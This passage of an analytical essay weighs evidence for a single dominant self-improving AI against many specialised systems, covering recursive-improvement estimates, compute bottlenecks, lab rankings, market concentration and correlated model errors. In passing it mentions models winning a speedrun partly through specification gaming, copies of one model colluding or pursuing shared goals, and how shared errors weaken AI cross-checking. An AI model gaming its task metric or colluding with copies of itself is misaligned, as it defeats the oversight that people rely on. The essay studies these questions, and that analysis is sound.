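| Ho and Whitfill, counting staff and computing at OpenAI | About 0.96 |

Both measures of effort leave out some of the work, because language model researchers borrow ideas from computer vision and OpenAI borrows from universities. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than the work they counted. If the missing work as a whole did too, the true *r* is higher than the estimates.

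Estimates of software progress vary even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In one, the computing needed to reach a given ability in pretraining falls to a third each year. Others cover all stages of training and put the annual gain at 3.5 times and 10 times. If research effort triples every year, a threefold gain in efficiency gives an *r* of 1, and a tenfold gain gives 2.1. Another estimate, of 2.5 times for the largest models, gives 0.83. The choice of estimate alone can therefore change the conclusion about whether the loop accelerates.

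Figures for recent models are especially uncertain because Cunningham and colleagues found little data on how much computing developers have used for training since 2024. A model that reaches a given ability with less computing must have better software, so researchers who overestimate the computing used to train the newest models will underestimate both the growth of software efficiency and *r*.

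### Does scarce computing power block the loop?

Chan and colleagues estimate that the computers OpenAI already uses to run its models could do the work of 2 million to 200 million human researchers, if the models were good enough. But these AI systems would have to share the computers that a few thousand people now use for experiments, so most of the systems might have to wait.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing. Under a common economic formula, doubling the number of researchers without adding computers would then raise research effort by only 26%. Under the same formula, *r* falls to a third of its estimated value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

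A stricter formula sets a ceiling on the speed of research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the version that sceptics use, which looks like this if labour and computing have equal weight:

speed of research = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and labour is unlimited, the first term vanishes and research can go at most 2⁵ = 32 times as fast as today. That cap would prevent an endless explosion, but at that speed, a year of progress at today's rate would take less than two weeks, until some other limit slowed research.

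The data don't show which formula is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour seemed able to replace computing when they counted all research computing alike, but not when they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models.

The main question is therefore whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they can, better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which eases the shortage. But if companies use the computing power they save to train larger models, and every useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of those models, they can run no more experiments than before.

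Experiments could help to settle this. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers computing budgets of random size and comparing how much they discover. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects to the idea that self-improvement would keep accelerating. Chalmers had assumed that a more intelligent machine would be proportionately better at designing its successor. Thorstad thinks this is a very strong claim with little evidence behind it. He doubts it because good ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits the rest, and chips and energy supplies have physical limits. He also notes that exponential growth in computing has tended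 to produce only linear gains on tasks such as chess.

Thorstad is right that ideas become harder to find, but this doesn't settle whether the loop accelerates. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that it takes 18 times as much research effort to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s, which is about four doublings of effort. Density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore still produced about five doublings of density, even though chips are a standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. These figures measure effort by spending, some of which went on equipment, so the value of *r* for researchers alone would be lower.

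The argument from slow parts is stronger because it is the same as the argument about scarce computing, which nobody has answered with good data. Physical limits will eventually bring *r* below 1, as Chan and colleagues accept, but we can't infer from this whether *r* would fall below 1 before or after AI surpassed people in every field.

The linear gains in performance may partly reflect the choice of scale. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. But nobody knows how much better a model with 15 more points is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, so claims about steady or accelerating improvement lack a firm basis. The loop depends on how much more research a higher-scoring model can do, not on whether scores rise in a straight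 line.

Thorstad's case is therefore a good reason not to be confident that there will be an intelligence explosion, but a weaker reason to think one very unlikely. Since he wrote, several estimates of *r* have been close to 1 or above it, so an *r* slightly above 1 is no longer an extraordinary claim.

### How strong is the loop now?

All of this assumes that AI does the research alone. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the present, when people and AI share the work. They take software efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year, so *r* is about 1. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch index. To keep the acceleration going without more people or computers, a seven-point gain would have to triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

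Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by 9%, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerate. If Claude only doubled their output, each point raised productivity by 4%.

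A different estimate of software progress would change the conclusion. If efficiency grows tenfold each year while effort triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. The threshold also applies to an average over more than a year, and newer models may help more. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who made the calculation, wrote for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

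Developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

| Developer | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work done by AI with only high-level supervision | 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing spent on running coding models | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
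| OpenAI | Share of working days on which contributors to Codex added code that took very high effort | About 2% to 8%, spring 2025 to spring 2026 |

Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figures, Cunningham and colleagues report the growth in computing, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports the figures for Codex. These figures show that AI is doing much more of the work, but they are weak evidence of how much faster the work goes. If a researcher used to spend 30% of the week writing code, an AI that did all of it instantly would make the researcher only about 1.4 times as fast. And because AI makes code easier to write, it may be writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

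Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's assessment of its own automation relied heavily on unpublished tests and monitoring. The most useful missing data is how each company divides its research budget among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With that, economists could calculate *r* from actual research effort instead of counting papers.

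### Has progress sped up?

If AI greatly speeds up AI research, models should eventually improve faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. But AI agents were not yet writing much of the developers' code, so self-improvement is an unlikely cause. Developers began training models to reason at length at about the same time. A similar jump in the trend could therefore come from one good human idea or from the start of self-improvement.

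Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused a similar argument in the spring of 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's release, cites Anthropic's own calculations that its rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where the new trend is taken to begin. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives several explanations other than AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have used much more computing than usual, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. A reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell back to the earlier trend.

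This kind of evidence also arrives late, because a faster trend becomes visible only after a company has built the better models (METR, 2026). Testing how well AI does research could give earlier warning.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the usual tests of AI as a researcher have weaknesses. Some set narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check, which leaves out open-ended research. Others submit AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, who are overworked and inconsistent.

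Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.

These results suggest that present models are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try. That is a serious obstacle to full automation, but two papers are a small sample. The test also measures whether an agent can complete a whole project on its own, and the loop could speed up before agents can do that. An agent that finds only small improvements might still be worth running if it can work on a thousand problems at once.

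Models do better when the goal is precise. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest in image recognition, where two models made most of their gains by adjusting the length of each training stage.

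### Many local tweaks or a few general methods

Even if AI greatly sped up AI research, that alone would not show that AI was heading for the singularity. A company might run thousands of specialised programs, such as one that writes faster code for a particular chip and another that filters training data. If each improved its own part of the process by trial and error, research could accelerate without a general intelligence or any deeper theory of learning.

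The acceleration might also stay within research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve AI from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Coding and mathematics can be checked quickly and reliably, so a loop in which AI improves AI could make models superhuman at both while they improved slowly at medicine or management. Such a loop could easily occur in the anti-singularity.

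Gains from local tweaks tend to run out, however. If a company's programs already use 50% of its chips' computing power, better code can at most double that. Gains in one part of a process also stop mattering much once another part uses most of the computing. If two steps each take half the computing and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect some "growth spurts" that look like the start of an explosion and then stall.

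A slow loop would not rule out the singularity either. With λ at 0.8, software could still become a thousand times as efficient in under eight years, and companies would be adding chips during that time. People might also discover a general method themselves, and research at an ordinary pace could then produce a single superintelligence.

We would learn more from knowing the source of the gains as well as their speed. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column starts from even odds.

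| Observation | Probability in the singularity | Probability in the anti-singularity | Belief in the singularity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast loop, mostly general methods | 45% | 5% | 90% |
| Fast loop, mostly local tweaks | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Slow loop | 45% | 65% | 41% |

Someone who learned only that the loop was fast would move from 50% to 61%. Learning where the gains came from could then raise that to 90% or lower it to 25%.

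The NanoGPT records show how researchers might tell the difference. The average record cut training time by only about 4%, so the records look like a long series of small tweaks. But one of the first introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's weights during training, which developers have since used in the large language models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 attempts at a version of the speedrun with 18 AI models. Prime Intellect, the company that ran them, is less sure that methods found this way will generally work in larger models.

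Researchers could test whether the improvements AI finds are general by trying each one on models of other sizes and on networks that learn something other than language, such as weather or protein structure. Measuring the gains in doublings would make the results easy to compare. The NanoGPT contestants achieved about five doublings of speed in all. If three of those doublings also appeared in a network for forecasting weather, about 60% of the gain would have come from general methods.

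This count would still miss some local work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to keep rewriting their software for faster chips and larger groups of chips just to keep using the same fraction of the chips' power. This work doesn't appear as a gain in measured efficiency because it only prevents a fall. A company could record what share of its AI and human working hours goes into such rewriting. If that share kept rising as the models improved, AI research would increasingly resemble the anti-singularity, with more local work needed to keep up the same pace. In the singularity, better models should find methods that still work when the chips change.

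## How many separate systems share the lead

In the singularity, we would expect one system to pull away eventually, because an AI that kept speeding up its own improvement could leave every rival behind. In the anti-singularity, we would expect different systems to keep leading in different fields. Telling these outcomes apart by counting the leaders is harder than it seems, because the count depends on what people measure and what they treat as one system.

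### Services, agents and patchworks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI would consist of many services, such as translation and engineering design, instead of one agent with its own goals. He reasoned that if AI can gradually take over every human task, it can take over the tasks of AI research. Developers could then speed up AI progress without building a machine that rewrites itself. Some systems would design and test new AI products, which would stay fixed until somebody upgraded them. A translation system might know more history and chemistry than any person and still do nothing except translate.

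Like the anti-singularity, Drexler's world contains many systems, but he expects the services together to reach a superintelligent level. He also expects them to be able to develop new services, which is the general skill that the anti-singularity lacks. He allows that accelerating progress could concentrate AI in a few hands.

Critics answer that integrated agents would outcompete separate services. A service has to wait for someone to give it a task, and each hand-over between services can lose information that an agent working on the whole project would keep. Companies in a hurry would therefore give agents more and more of the work. Drexler anticipated the argument about speed. He thinks quality matters more than speed in strategic planning, and that a system able to make excellent decisions could just as well suggest excellent options to a person. This is a reason to leave large decisions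 to people, but it doesn't show that separate services would do the work better.

Recent evidence on how AI research is being automated leans towards Drexler's critics. In machine-learning competitions, one long session of a simple coding agent did at least as well as elaborate harnesses when the model was strong. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. Companies are automating much of AI research with general agents rather than the diverse set of specialised tools Drexler expected.

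*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests a third view, that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents none of which has it alone. In the paper's example, an agent producing a financial report sends a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse trends, then writes the summary itself. The argument for such networks is largely economic, since a frontier model costs too much for most tasks and businesses will buy something cheaper that is good enough. Standard protocols that let agents find and hire one another would make the network denser. A patchwork AGI might emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better way of sharing out the tasks.

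| View | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Integrated agent | One model completes whole projects, and adding specialists stops helping |
| Services | Some systems build products and others run them, while people choose the goals |
| Patchwork | Groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, and stable clusters of agents form that exchange a great deal of information |

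A thousand copies of one general model could together solve problems that a single copy can't, so solving such problems isn't a sure sign of a patchwork of specialised systems. Tomašev and colleagues mention that the agents may be copies of one base model. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by giving the same problems and budget to a mixed team and to a team of copies of its best member. If the mixed team solved 70% of the problems and the copies solved 50%, the differences between the agents would matter. If both solved 70%, the network would only be supplying more labour from one general model.

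### The gap between the leading developers

Artificial Analysis combines a model's results on about ten tests of knowledge, coding and professional work into a score, the Intelligence Index. The February figures below come from The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the April ones from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the July ones from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

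| 2026 | Leading model | Best model from another company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google), 57 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 53 | 4 |
| April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), 60 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) and Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), 57 | 3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), 61 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), 59 | 2 |

Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its tests, so the gaps within each row are more reliable than the changes between rows.

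The order changed again in the autumn. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google seventh, behind Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. By the end of October, Google was first with Gemini 4 Carbon. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis placed OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. The lead had passed between companies at least four times since February.

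Google rose from seventh to first in about eight weeks. This suggests that any leader could soon be overtaken, but also that the ranking was a poor guide to Google's real position in September, when it had probably already done much of the work on the new model. Rankings cover only the models that outsiders can test, so a company could be months ahead or behind without anyone else knowing.

It also isn't always clear which system leads. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first, while Epoch AI's index ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first, with Claude Fable 5 at 161 and Opus 5 at 159. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the two-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 equals about 52 days of progress. A single release can close a gap of that size, and releases come quickly. In September, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, according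 to Artificial Analysis.

### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and adapt it, so people could keep building specialised systems from these models regardless of what the leading companies did. This matters less the further open-weight models fall behind the leading ones.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025, and an average of four months behind between January and May 2026. It gives longer lags for particular skills, about seven months on a test of furniture assembly in September and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. Britain's AI Security Institute had put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's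 open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single measure, because that hides which abilities the open models have matched.

The size of the lag can also seem different depending on whether it is measured in months or points. Epoch AI equates the average lag of four months with 8 points on its index, but at the usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two figures would agree if the best closed models had been improving at about 24 points a year over the period studied.

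An open model can be only a few months behind a closed model with a similar score and still be far behind the leader, if the leader has just made a large jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the months between each open model and the first closed model that scored at least as well. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index and matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But by then the leader was Claude Fable 5, with a score of 60.

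### Shares of computing power and revenue

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. For three firms with 40%, 35% and 25% of a market, it is

40² + 35² + 25² = 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the index. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, here 2.9. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

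The index can be applied to computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the five best-resourced American developers was using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
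| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The index for these five is about 2,220, the same as for 4.5 firms of equal size. However, the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. If OpenAI's share was 12.5% and every user outside the five was small, the index for the whole world was about 430.

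Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even if the five had equal shares, their holdings alone would put the index at about 1,000. Epoch AI also reported that Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

AI revenue is harder to divide up because some companies earn it indirectly through advertising and cloud services. Epoch AI estimated in October that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If these eight firms were the whole market, the two American ones would have 91% of the revenue and the index would be above 4,100.

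The index is 430, 1,000, 2,220 or 4,100, depending on how one defines the market. Someone could therefore pick the highest figure to argue that AI is becoming a monopoly, or the lowest to argue the opposite.

The index also leaves out things that matter to the question of one AI or many, such as how good each firm's model is. Three firms could have shares of 40%, 35% and 25% whether their models were equally good or the largest firm's model was a year ahead but too expensive for most customers. The index doesn't measure how often the lead changes, and would stay at 3,450 if the three firms swapped places every month. It also doesn't account for firms' reliance on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power. Anthropic rents mostly from Google and Amazon, and SpaceXAI's parent company now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A supplier that stopped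 renting out capacity could change the order of the leaders without improving its own model.

### What counts as one system?

Suppose the second and third of those three firms build their products on the same licensed model. The index is still 3,450 when calculated by firm, but it is 40² + 60² = 5,200 when calculated by model. If each firm runs a thousand agents, the market contains three thousand agents, three firms and two models.

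Which of these to count depends on the purpose. Someone worried about power should count the people or systems that make the final decisions. Ten thousand copies of a model count as one decision-maker if a company runs them all under one set of instructions, or if they pursue a shared goal of their own. Drexler thinks it is a mistake to assume that a group of very capable AIs will behave like one agent, and he expects collusion between them to be fragile. But copies of one model may cooperate more easily than rivals do. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the copies can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinating agent could deal with every other agent directly, without the layers of management a human organisation needs. This weakens the objection in *The Anti-Singularity* that an AI bureaucracy would have every problem of a modern human one.

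For reliability, the relevant count is the number of systems that fail in different ways. If there are many AIs, each adapted to its own environment, a fault in one should leave most of the others working. That benefit would be much smaller if models from different companies made the same mistakes.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and calculated how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. This method excludes questions on which two models agree simply because both are right, which would be most questions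 for two good models.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement found | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs that agreed more than expected | 100% | 97.5% |

Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

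Kim and colleagues then examined which features of a pair of models predicted agreement. On Helm, models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than others. Accuracy had a much larger effect, with expected agreement rising from 60% to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, being from the same company added 6.6 points and sharing a basic design added 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy added about 5. On both, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

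The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem, though. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would also increase agreement. Suppose two models are both marked wrong on 6% of the questions, and on a third of those the key is mistaken and both models gave the right answer. They will agree on all of that third, so even if they agree on only a third of the rest, they will agree on 56% of the questions they were both marked wrong on. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real mistakes.

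Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected with only five or six employers ranking independently at random. Some of the agreement may have been justified, because all the employers used the same job description and some applicants fit it badly.

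Shared mistakes make it harder for AIs to check one another. At the rate found on Helm, someone who compares two models' answers and investigates only the differences will miss 60% of the questions that both models get wrong. They would miss only a third if the models' wrong answers were unrelated.

Kim and colleagues cite two studies with similar results. A 2025 study by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. *HumanSightBench* also includes questions that every model failed, which fits this pattern. These shared weaknesses are slight evidence against the anti-singularity, in which we would expect each system's weaknesses to reflect its own surroundings. But these models all learned from much the same text, so they shared their surroundings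 too. It would be more surprising if a language model made the same mistakes as a system trained only on measurements.

Models that make the same mistakes can still serve different purposes. A hundred models with identical blind spots could belong to a hundred rivals, so correlated errors leave fewer independent safeguards but just as many competing powers.

### General models that manage cheaper ones

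In July 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced indices for six fields, including law, medicine, finance and engineering, adding to its existing indices for coding and agentic work. Claude Fable 5 came first in all eight, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. If ability were specific to each field, we would expect different models to lead in different fields. The order did vary by field below the top few places.

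The models differed much more in price than in ability. In the strategy and operations index, Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03, while their scores differed by 12 points. Companies can therefore save a great deal by having an expensive model plan the work and cheap ones carry it out. Meta designed its Muse Ember model, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens (units of text), to carry out such work.

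Specialised versions are also on sale. Ant Group released a model for finance in September, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. A market with both a leading general model and many cheap or specialised ones looks like the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe, but also like the mixed case, in which one general system directs the specialists.

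Measures of how companies use AI can support either description, depending on whether they count tasks or spending. Suppose a company sends 90% of its tasks to the model that costs $0.03 per task and 10% to the one that costs $3.48. The average task costs about 38 cents, roughly a ninth of the expensive model's price. The cheap model handles most of the tasks, but the expensive one receives 93% of the spending.

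Counting the systems would reveal less than recording which model divides the work and whether the company has to redesign that division for each new field. If one model could plan the work for a hospital, a law firm and a factory without special preparation, its planning would be a general skill, even if many specialised systems carried out the steps.

### A close race can still have one winner

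Several companies were close together in late 2026, but that is weak evidence that they will stay close, because the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, three months apart. If they improve by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the leader is 3.5 points ahead. If AI began to speed up AI research and progress became ten times as fast, the leader would be 35 points ahead. That is more than the 24-point gap between o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and Claude Fable 5.

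Whether one company would win then depends on what it could do in three months and how easily others could copy it. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that nothing stays secret for long. In August 2026 it reported that open models had caught up with the first closed model of each new generation in half the time they took for the previous one. Part of the reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one.

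However, rivals can distil only from a model they can use. If a company kept its best model for its own research, rivals could not train on its answers, and the model would not appear in public rankings. The most useful measure of the race would therefore be the gap between the best model a company has and the best one it sells. A partial substitute is how the company divides its computing power between research and serving customers. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. If a leading company moved most of its computing power back to research and released fewer models, close public rankings would be much weaker evidence that several companies share the lead.

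The closeness of today's leading systems is weak evidence for the anti-singularity. Suppose the chance of seeing it was 90% if the anti-singularity is coming and 80% if one system will eventually dominate in a singularity. Seeing it would then raise a 50% belief in the anti-singularity to 53%.

Money alone could produce a monopoly, so a monopoly would not be a sign of superintelligence. Clawdbytes (2026) summarises Epoch AI's calculations: if OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, their combined share would double in under three years and reach about 80% within five. The calculations do not depend on their models becoming any more general than today's.

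The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would change more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their computing power grew at those rates from the end of 2025, Anthropic would catch up in about 16 months but would need another eight years to have ten times as much as OpenAI. A lead that grew much faster than the leader's spending would be better evidence that its AI was improving itself.

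Law could also create a monopoly. A government could license only one developer, or take over the largest data centres in the name of security. The resulting monopoly might own only narrow systems, each with its own engineers and training data. It would be Bostrom's singleton only if it, or the government behind it, could overrule every other power. The NG30 question about an arms race measures spending and the size of companies, so it would not show whether anyone had that power either.

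If a court made such a monopoly share its computers and patents, the result would show where its position came from. If rivals then matched its products within a year, its position would have depended on capital and law. If they kept falling further behind in every field despite having the same resources, the company would probably have an AI that could do something theirs could not.
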